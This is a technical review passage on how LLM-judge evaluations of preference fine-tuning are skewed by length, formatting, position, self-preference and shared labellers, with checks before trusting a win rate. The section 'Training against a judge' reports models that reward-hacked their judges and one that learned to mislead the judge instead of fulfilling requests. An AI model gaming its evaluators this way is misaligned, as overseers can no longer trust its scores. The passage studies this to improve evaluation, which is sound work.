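Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the reader wants to compare answers as if they had the same length. A developer choosing which model to release may not want that, because users will read the answers at their actual length. The correction is more useful for supporting a claim of transfer than for refuting one, because a gain that remains after it is probably not due to length alone, while a gain that disappears may have come from either padding or worthwhile detail.

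*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared GPT-4o's preference labels with those from the larger-model rule. The two sets agreed on 80.5% of pairs, and the models trained on them had similar averages over 11 benchmarks, 62.9 and 63.4. But the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers and got a low length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers think the length correction probably caused the low score.

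This explanation is incomplete because the correction does not penalize length itself. If GPT-4o's labels had only added padding, the raw score would have risen and the corrected score would have stayed about the same. A lower corrected score means either that the answers were worse given their length or that the regression removed credit for useful detail.

The effect is also limited. If the standard deviation of the length differences were 1,000 characters and $\phi_m$ were 0.8, the roughly 200 extra characters in that model's answers would change a score near 50% by only about 4 points. If the model trained on GPT-4o's labels had the higher raw score, length correction would be a plausible reason for its lower corrected score. If its raw score were also lower, something else would have to explain the gap. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a more recent paper on preference fine-tuning, reports both raw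 and corrected scores, which allows this check.

### Style control

Length is only one feature of an answer's appearance. A model may also learn to use more headings, lists and bold text, and the length-controlled win rate does not correct for these. Style control extends the regression to include them. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced it for human votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The formula adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

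$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_{k} c_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in one style feature. The four features are the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, then normalizes the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equal, with a ratio of 0.02 before normalization, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a ratio of 0.33.

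Arena uses the same coefficients $c_k$ for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each one. Arena can share coefficients across models because its votes cover many pairings of models. Ranking the models by $r$ alone gives the style-controlled leaderboard.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalization puts each feature in units of its standard deviation, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

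Formatting still mattered for some models. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th place, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. With both controls, Claude 3 Opus ranked 10th, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena planned to add this version to every category of its leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard based on human preferences that also uses style control.

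Even with more style features, the regression can still remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression may then attribute some of the gain in accuracy to style. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly, because an analysis of existing votes cannot rule out this kind of confounding.

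Arena-Hard applies style control to a model judge's verdicts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes the benchmark as reporting raw win rates and, where possible, style-controlled ones. In Liu and colleagues' sample of 23 models, style control slightly lowered Arena-Hard's correlation with Arena's own style-controlled ranking, from 0.905 to 0.882. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked eighth both on Arena and by its raw Arena-Hard score, but style control moved it up to second on Arena-Hard.

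## Checking the judge for bias

Correcting for length leaves a judge's other biases in place. The judge may score an answer higher because of its position in the prompt, its formatting or the model that wrote it. For a claim about preference fine-tuning, a bias matters most when it affects the two checkpoints differently. A judge that gives bulleted lists higher scores will inflate the gain if training made the model write more lists, but will have little effect if the checkpoints use lists equally often.

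### Position

An evaluator can measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, then calculating lean and consistency. Lean is the share of verdicts for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second, so it is zero for a balanced judge. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, measured both for twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges could declare ties. These are some of the results:

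| Judge | Lean towards the first answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.48 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.16 | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.01 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.01 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87% |

The small judges strongly favor the first answer, while the strongest judges barely favor either position. But a judge that favors neither position can still be inconsistent, as Qwen 3 32B changed almost a third of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, mostly from a preference to a tie or the reverse.

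Soumik found a small position bias, a lean of at most 0.04 in five judges, using pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily see that a tie is correct. Position matters more when the answers differ slightly and the judge must choose. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The summaries of each article were about equally long, and the judges could not declare ties. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge chose the same position in both orders and so picked a different summary each time.

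The layout also determined which position the judge favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came last, the judge chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. A measurement of position bias therefore applies only to the prompt template used to obtain it.

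Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better. Two checkpoints of one model are likely to produce many such pairs. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the position bias, but a pair whose winner changes with the order then counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If the winner changes on 40% of pairs and the trained model wins 60% of the rest, its win rate is 56%. Reporting the 40% as well lets readers see how much of the benchmark the judge could not decide.

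Swapping the order of the answers can make a judge appear less accurate. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer in each pair is clearly better, Soumik's rule of recording a tie when the two orders disagree lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. A tie is always wrong on such a test, whereas judging those pairs in only one order would give the right answer about half the time. A win rate that counts ties as half a win doesn't have this problem.

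Zarei and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts more stable by letting the judges answer "Equal" and having them write an assessment of each summary before comparing the two on separate criteria, such as fluency. Together, these changes reduced the share of order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But much of the stability came from ties. The judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show whether those ties were correct.

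### What a judge's overall verdict reflects

Position bias cancels out over both orders, but a preference for a certain style does not. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared answers on five separate criteria as well as overall. The instructions did not say how to weigh the criteria. The researchers then scored a set of models, mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different fine-tuning, and correlated the score on each criterion with the overall score. These are the averages for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

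| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, because the same judge gave both the overall verdict and the verdicts on each criterion. It may have picked a winner and then rated the winner's style as better. Correctness also tracked the overall score fairly closely.

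A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues altered the highest-scoring model's answers in four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making one important fact wrong in each answer lowered the score by 13%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and giving them a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The changes were not equally severe, since one wrong fact is a small part of a long answer, while the sarcasm was meant to irritate throughout. Still, an important factual error usually lowered an answer's score only a little.

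To compare judged scores with objective ones, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. All its questions have known correct answers. They tested three Llama 3 8B models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
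| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The Arena-Hard score rose by half or more in every case. The instruction-following score changed by no more than 2 points, within its margin of error of about 3.5 points. The world knowledge score fell each time by more than its margin of 0.5. More SFT data raised all three objective scores, but Arena-Hard did not follow the same trend.

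These results come from small models, one preference dataset and one judged benchmark. The Arena-Hard scores also lack a correction for length, so longer answers may explain part of the rise.

A comparison of eight leading models suggests that such gaps come partly from the judge and partly from a difference between what people like and what objective tests measure. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at just 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two suites of questions with known answers. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated somewhat better with those suites, but still only moderately, at 0.65 and 0.68.

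### Formatting in newer judges

Soumik isolated one part of style by presenting the same content in markdown, with headings, lists and bold text, and in plain prose, so the correct verdict is a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks markdown minus the share on which it picks prose. A judge that picks markdown 80% of the time and prose 10% of the time scores 0.70.

Soumik also measured how often each judge agreed with people on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, using a minimal prompt and two other procedures. One asked the judge to reason step by step. The other, a combined procedure, also gave the judge a list of criteria and showed it each pair in both orders.

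| Judge | Markdown bias, minimal prompt | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, step-by-step reasoning | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the judges other than GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large.

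Step-by-step reasoning reduced markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The combined procedure raised Claude's agreement with people the most, by 11.5 points, but its markdown bias rose slightly, to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often and still overvalue formatting.

Soumik recommends putting all answers in the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. A developer can run the judge on both checkpoints' answers twice, once as written and once with the markdown removed. If a 6-point gain shrinks to 2 points, formatting probably accounts for most of the gain. The test works less well for answers with tables or code, because removing the markup may make them worse.

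### Self-preference

A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because those answers are better. To detect self-preference, an evaluator has to hold quality fixed, for example by comparing how different judges rate the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Eight models each answered every question. All eight then ranked the answers from first to last without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers computed

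$$\text{rank bias} = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

where $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the model that wrote the answer and $\bar{r}_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank from the other seven. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is 2.

| Model | Average rank from all judges | Win rate for its own answers when it is the judge | Rank bias |
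|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 |

A judge's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answers than the other judges do. The average across all eight models was 1.22 places. Claude Opus 5's bias was 0.97, close to the largest value it could have had, because the other judges already ranked its answers around second. Both Qwen models also ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Win rates alone would make Opus look extremely biased and the Qwen models look fair, because they don't account for how the other judges ranked the same answers.

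Judges favor their own answers even when the authors' names are hidden. In a subset of 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the list of scoring criteria also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. Their results show that models rate their own answers more highly than other models do. They had not finished the physicians' review, so they could not show which ratings are more accurate.

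Mikhailov and colleagues used human labels to measure, for each judge and each related model, how much more often the judge preferred that model's answers than people did. They subtracted the same figure for six unrelated control judges. Suppose people prefer a GPT model's answers on 50% of pairs, a GPT judge prefers them on 62%, and the control judges prefer them on 54%. The GPT judge exceeds people by 12 points, but the control judges also exceed people by 4, which reflects something judges in general overrate, such as length. The estimate of self-preference is the remaining 8 points.

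By this measure, nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model showed self-preference of 5 to 11 points. Judges did not always favour models from their own family. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Self-preference was strongest in verdicts on overall quality, which most judged benchmarks use.

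Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in their study of summaries. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was the only model that both wrote and judged. The win rate it gave its own summaries was within 1.5 points of the rate the other three judges gave them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of those three judges were also OpenAI models, so a preference shared by the family would not have shown up. The researchers also say that the design could miss effects smaller than the ordinary disagreement between judges, which averaged about 6 points. And summaries of equal length that cover the same article may give a judge little of its own style to recognise.

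The three studies are therefore compatible. Self-preference is common in open-ended answers, but its size varies so much between judges that a developer cannot reuse a correction from another study.

The cause of self-preference is also uncertain. One proposal is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they would have been likely to write. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar explanation for a different bias, the tendency of most judges to favour answers in English. For the judge examined most closely, answers with lower perplexity were more likely to win, but the correlation was modest, and the preference for English remained when perplexity was equal. Low perplexity may likewise explain only part of self-preference.

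### Three judges, one ranking

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge changed AlpacaEval's results. Three models judged the same answers. Each row gives one judge's win rates for four models against GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
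| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large even preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. Dubois and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

With Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus's own score was about 3 points higher, and the other three non-baseline models scored 3 to 10 points lower. With Mistral Large as the judge, every score was higher, but its own rose most, by 13 points. These shifts did not change the ranking because the models were far apart. That is reassuring for ranking models this different, but less so for measuring a training gain, because two checkpoints often differ by only a few points.

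Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the same model offers some protection against judge bias. If a Llama judge favours Llama answers, it will probably favour both checkpoints of a Llama model, and much of the bias will cancel. This protection fails if DPO moves the model's answers closer to the kind of answer the judge favours.

### When the judge shares a source with the training labels

Preference fine-tuning can teach a model the judge's biases when the judge, or a related model, labelled the preferences. Suppose GPT-4.1 slightly overrates answers that open with a summary. If it labels the training pairs, it marks more of these answers as preferred, and the trained model writes more of them. If GPT-4.1 then judges the benchmark, the trained model's score rises even if users don't care about opening summaries.

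*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a closely related case, in which the language model judging a trained model is related to the one that wrote its training data. The two may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured models trained on data from a related model. The paper also reports that this bias is harder to detect than those found earlier. For example, checking whether a judge favours its own answers would miss it, since the judge did not write the answers it favours.

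The simplest check is to judge the same answers again with a model from another developer. If the DPO checkpoint gains 9 points with the related judge and 4 with the unrelated one, the difference may come from preferences the related judge shares with the checkpoint, or one judge may be better at detecting real improvements.

A second training run can separate these explanations more clearly. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint and the same pairs of answers, the developer trains one model on GPT-4.1's labels and another on a Claude model's labels, then has both labellers compare the two trained models. If GPT-4.1 prefers the model trained on its labels 58% of the time, while Claude prefers that model only 48% of the time, each judge favours the model trained on its own labels. A difference in the judges' general ability would not by itself produce that pattern.

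Published results often include neither check. For example, Feuer and colleagues' Arena-Hard gains came from training on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled, and the benchmark's judge was GPT-4 Turbo.

### Training against a judge

With DPO on a fixed dataset, a model can pick up a labeller's preferences only from the pairs in that dataset. Reinforcement learning gives the model more opportunity to exploit a judge, because it keeps writing new answers and learns which ones score well. In 2024, researchers showed that giving the same answer to every prompt could achieve high scores on judged benchmarks.

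Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a controlled setting in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120b, score answers from 0 to 9. They then used those scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen 3 models. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first, partly by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers used the small judges' scores as the reward for training three models of four to eight billion parameters. Finally, the reference judge scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

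When the small judge gave scores directly, the result was ordinary reward hacking. Its scores climbed towards the maximum, while the reference judge's rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

When the small judge reasoned first, the reference judge's scores kept rising too. But the researchers read more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of fulfilling the request.

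The high scores carried over to Arena-Hard version 2, which uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, here with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the creative-writing prompts, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek R1 and more than 4 points above Gemini 2.5, although its answers were not better. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a second model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on those and 90.8% on creative writing.

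Changing the judge is a useful check for preferences shared by the judge and the training signal, but it cannot rule out reward hacking. GPT-4.1 neither labelled the data nor rewarded the model, and the benchmark differed from the training in nearly every way that would normally make it untargeted.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a weak safeguard. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, a reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a direct judge with written scoring criteria scored 89.7. But training against them had very different results, and neither produced a reliably better model. The answers used to measure agreement came from ordinary models, not from models that had learned to exploit the judge being tested.

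The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which was some warning of a problem. A sudden jump like this is a good reason to read the answers from just before and after it.

### Checks to run before trusting a score

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when one of the five best judges disagreed with people, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. A majority vote among the five did no better than the best judge alone.

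The judge's written explanation is not a reliable check either, because a coherent explanation shows only that the judge was consistent. When people read explanations for verdicts that contradicted the human label, 87% of the explanations clearly supported the wrong verdict.

Before treating a higher win rate as an improvement, a developer can run these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Judge every pair in both orders with the exact prompt used for the benchmark, and report how many verdicts change.
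2. Remove the markdown from both checkpoints' answers and judge them again, leaving out prompts that need tables or code.
3. Repeat the comparison with a judge that is unrelated to the evaluated model, the preference labeller and any model that wrote the training answers.
4. Read at least 60 of the trained model's answers, chosen at random. If a fault affects one answer in twenty, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including it.
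5. Ask people to compare a random sample of answers from the two checkpoints without knowing which is which. If they do not share the judge's preference, report the human result alongside the win rate and do not describe the gain as better instruction following.

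## What broad preference fine-tuning does to general benchmarks

Broad preference fine-tuning draws its prompts from many kinds of request, including everyday questions, mathematics and creative writing. Tülu 3 offers one of the clearest tests of what this does, because Ai2 released the checkpoints from before and after the DPO stage. Pyatkin and colleagues give these scores for the eight-billion-parameter model:

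| Benchmark | What it tests | SFT | DPO | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Preference of a model judge | 12.4 | 33.5 | ×3.6 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths problems | 76.2 | 84.3 | ×1.7 |
| IFEval | Familiar constraints | 72.8 | 81.1 | ×1.6 |
| IFBench | Unfamiliar constraints | 20.7 | 25.5 | ×1.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65.9 | 68.7 | ×1.1 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 69.7 | 68.7 | ×0.95 |

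The last column makes gains from different starting points easier to compare. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a gain from 12.4% to 33.5% raises the odds from 0.14 to 0.50, or 3.6 times.

The small fall on BBH is probably noise. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also evaluated the same checkpoints and reported 69.2 for both. In that evaluation, scores rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH and from 46.8 to 56.1 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, fell from 86.2 to 84.7.

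Some of these gains don't count as transfer, because Ai2 consulted IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and MATH while choosing its data. IFBench is the cleanest test of transfer in the table. Its gain of 4.8 points on 300 prompts is about the same size as the gain in the earlier worked example, where the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

### Why the judged score moved most

Length is probably not the main reason for the jump on AlpacaEval 2. Ai2 reports the length-controlled win rate, and the preferred answers in Tülu 3's preference data averaged 444 tokens, compared with 441 for the rejected ones.

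A better explanation is that DPO and AlpacaEval 2 both compare whole answers, so anything that makes an answer more appealing can raise the win rate. Making an answer clearer doesn't raise its score on GSM8K if the final number is wrong, or on IFBench if it breaks the constraint.

The labeller and judge are both OpenAI models, so shared preferences could also contribute to the jump. But the jump does not depend on OpenAI's labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* kept the SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no model judging the pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original data in the same set-up. Qwen 2.5 3B scores only 17.8, so the trained model did not reach 36.1 by copying the answers it learned from.

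### A larger model trained against a reward model

*Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a similar jump in a 49-billion-parameter model. In each of two rounds, the model wrote new answers to general prompts, a reward model scored them, and a method related to DPO trained the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, which multiplies the odds of winning by 3.3. NVIDIA reports that scores also rose on every other benchmark it used except IFEval.

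The other benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming and function calling (using outside software tools). Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted these skills, so the researchers speculate that the training helped the model make better use of knowledge and skills it already had.

This would be strong evidence of transfer if the sizes of the gains were known, but NVIDIA gives figures for this stage only on Arena-Hard. Comparing the published SFT and final scores doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage, because NVIDIA also ran reinforcement learning on checkable constraints and merged several checkpoints. From the SFT model to the final one, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025, though AIME has only 30 problems.

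The exception for IFEval was part of a wider pattern. NVIDIA found that training for either IFEval or Arena-Hard could lower the score on the other, so it chose a merged checkpoint as a compromise. Training can therefore make a model's responses more appealing to a judge while making the model worse at following exact instructions.

### When DPO lowers a judged score

Broad preference fine-tuning does not always raise scores on judged benchmarks. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train released chat models on UltraFeedback. One of them, SPPO, was a version of Gemma 2 9B already trained on UltraFeedback.

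| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average of six academic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 24.3 → 21.9 | 20.9 → 21.5 | 7.90 → 8.33 | 53.7 → 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.8 → 35.8 | 49.2 → 50.7 | 8.54 → 8.54 | 58.0 → 59.2 |
| SPPO | 47.6 → 40.4 | 55.6 → 52.8 | 8.40 → 8.41 | 57.8 → 58.8 |

Arena-Hard scores fell for all three models, while scores on the other judged benchmarks mostly held steady or rose. Qwen2's training would look like a success or a failure depending on whether a developer reported only MT-Bench or only Arena-Hard. Gemma's academic average rose, but about two thirds of that rise came from TruthfulQA.

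Zhang and colleagues blame DPO for ignoring the absolute quality of answers. If GPT-4 scored one answer 9 out of 10 and the other 8, DPO trains the model to make the second less likely, even though it is nearly as good. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, DPO substantially lowered the probability the Qwen model assigned to rejected answers with scores of 5 or more.

The remedy uses each pair twice. For a pair whose answers scored 9 and 8, the preferred answer is the first when the prompt asks for a 9 and the second when it asks for an 8. At test time the prompt asks for a 10. With this change, Arena-Hard rose to 30.1 for Qwen2, 43.9 for Gemma and 49.0 for SPPO. The doubled dataset doesn't explain the whole improvement over ordinary DPO, because using only half of the original pairs still gave 26.9 for Qwen2 and 41.3 for Gemma. UltraFeedback therefore contained useful information that ordinary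 DPO had not extracted.

The starting model matters too. In Feuer and colleagues' experiments, which also used UltraFeedback, the models whose Arena-Hard scores rose had been through only SFT and started at 18 or below. Zhang and colleagues' chat models were already much better, so they probably had less to learn from the dataset's answers.

### Data and algorithm

In preference fine-tuning, the choice of data has often mattered more than the choice of algorithm, though much of the research proposes new algorithms. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO on 14 preference datasets separately. The model's average score across six benchmark categories was 56.8 before this training and afterwards ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback.

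They then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, much less than the 9.5-point gap between the best and worst datasets. Its average lead was larger on some benchmarks, including coding (2.9 points) and AlpacaEval 2 (3.4 points).

More data did not reliably help. The average score was 58.0 with HelpSteer, which has about 9,000 pairs, and 58.1 with HH-RLHF, which has 159,000. Labelling the same answers differently made some difference. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Ranking answers by the average of the separate scores raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0.

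With the best dataset, instruction following rose from 44.2 to 52.8 and truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3, but factuality, measured with MMLU, stayed within one point of its starting value for every dataset. Ivison and colleagues concluded that the existing datasets improved chat ability and style but taught few new facts. The instruction-following score combines IFEval with two judged benchmarks, so part of that gain may reflect the judge's preferences.

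A more recent comparison avoids judges altogether. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained two SFT models with identical settings on five preference datasets and tested them on 14 benchmarks with known answers or program checks. These are the results for the four datasets that are not limited to programming:

| Preference data | IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average, Llama | Average, Qwen |
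|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 72.5 | 68.1 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 71.7 | 73.0 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 73.9 | 70.2 | 50.4 | 57.0 |

Every dataset raised both averages, so broad preference data can improve more than a judge's ratings. But training on UltraFeedback raised Qwen's IFEval score by nearly 8 points and lowered Llama's by about 1, even though both models were trained on the same SFT data. A gain in one model is therefore weak evidence that the same preference data will help another.

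Only Tülu 3's data improved IFEval strongly in both models, which is less surprising given that Ai2 had used IFEval during development. The data's gain on MATH looks robust, because two set-ups with very different scores showed almost the same gain. Djuhera and colleagues measured a rise of 10.6 points for Llama, from 12.1, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports a rise of 11.4 points, from 31.2.

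Many of the recorded preferences are doubtful. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers with an independent reward model, and its rankings matched the labels on only 70% to 80% of pairs in these four datasets. They used these scores and ratings of prompt quality to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks.

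### Learning from the contrast within a pair

The delta-learning hypothesis holds that the results of preference fine-tuning depend more on the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair than on how good the preferred answer is. If so, a model can learn from a pair even when it could already write something better than both answers.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this with an easily counted feature, bold section headings. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, since the model imitated the training answers. DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to the one with two increased it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.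 With DPO, the model learned the direction of the difference between the paired answers and went far beyond the number of headings in either one.

The next experiment targeted general quality instead of headings by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it came from preferred answers that were no better than what the model could already produce.

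At full scale, the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised it to 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself averaged 57.5.

A simplified mathematical model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Each question is a random list of $d$ numbers, and each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space that it uses to answer yes or no. Let $\theta^*$ be the direction that always answers correctly, $\hat\theta_c$ the teacher whose answers the training prefers, and $\hat\theta_r$ the weaker teacher, all with length one. If the training simply raises the log-probability of the first teacher's answers and lowers that of the second's, the average update points along $\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r$, and

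$$(\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r)\cdot\theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

Here $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles between each teacher and $\theta^*$, and a larger cosine means higher accuracy. A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a cosine of 0.59, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.31. The difference of 0.28 is positive, so the update has a component in the correct direction even for a student already right 80% of the time.

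The update also includes the teachers' mistakes. In a high-dimensional space, these are usually largely unrelated to the student's own mistakes, so moderate training helps before the teachers' mistakes build up. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs would improve the student.

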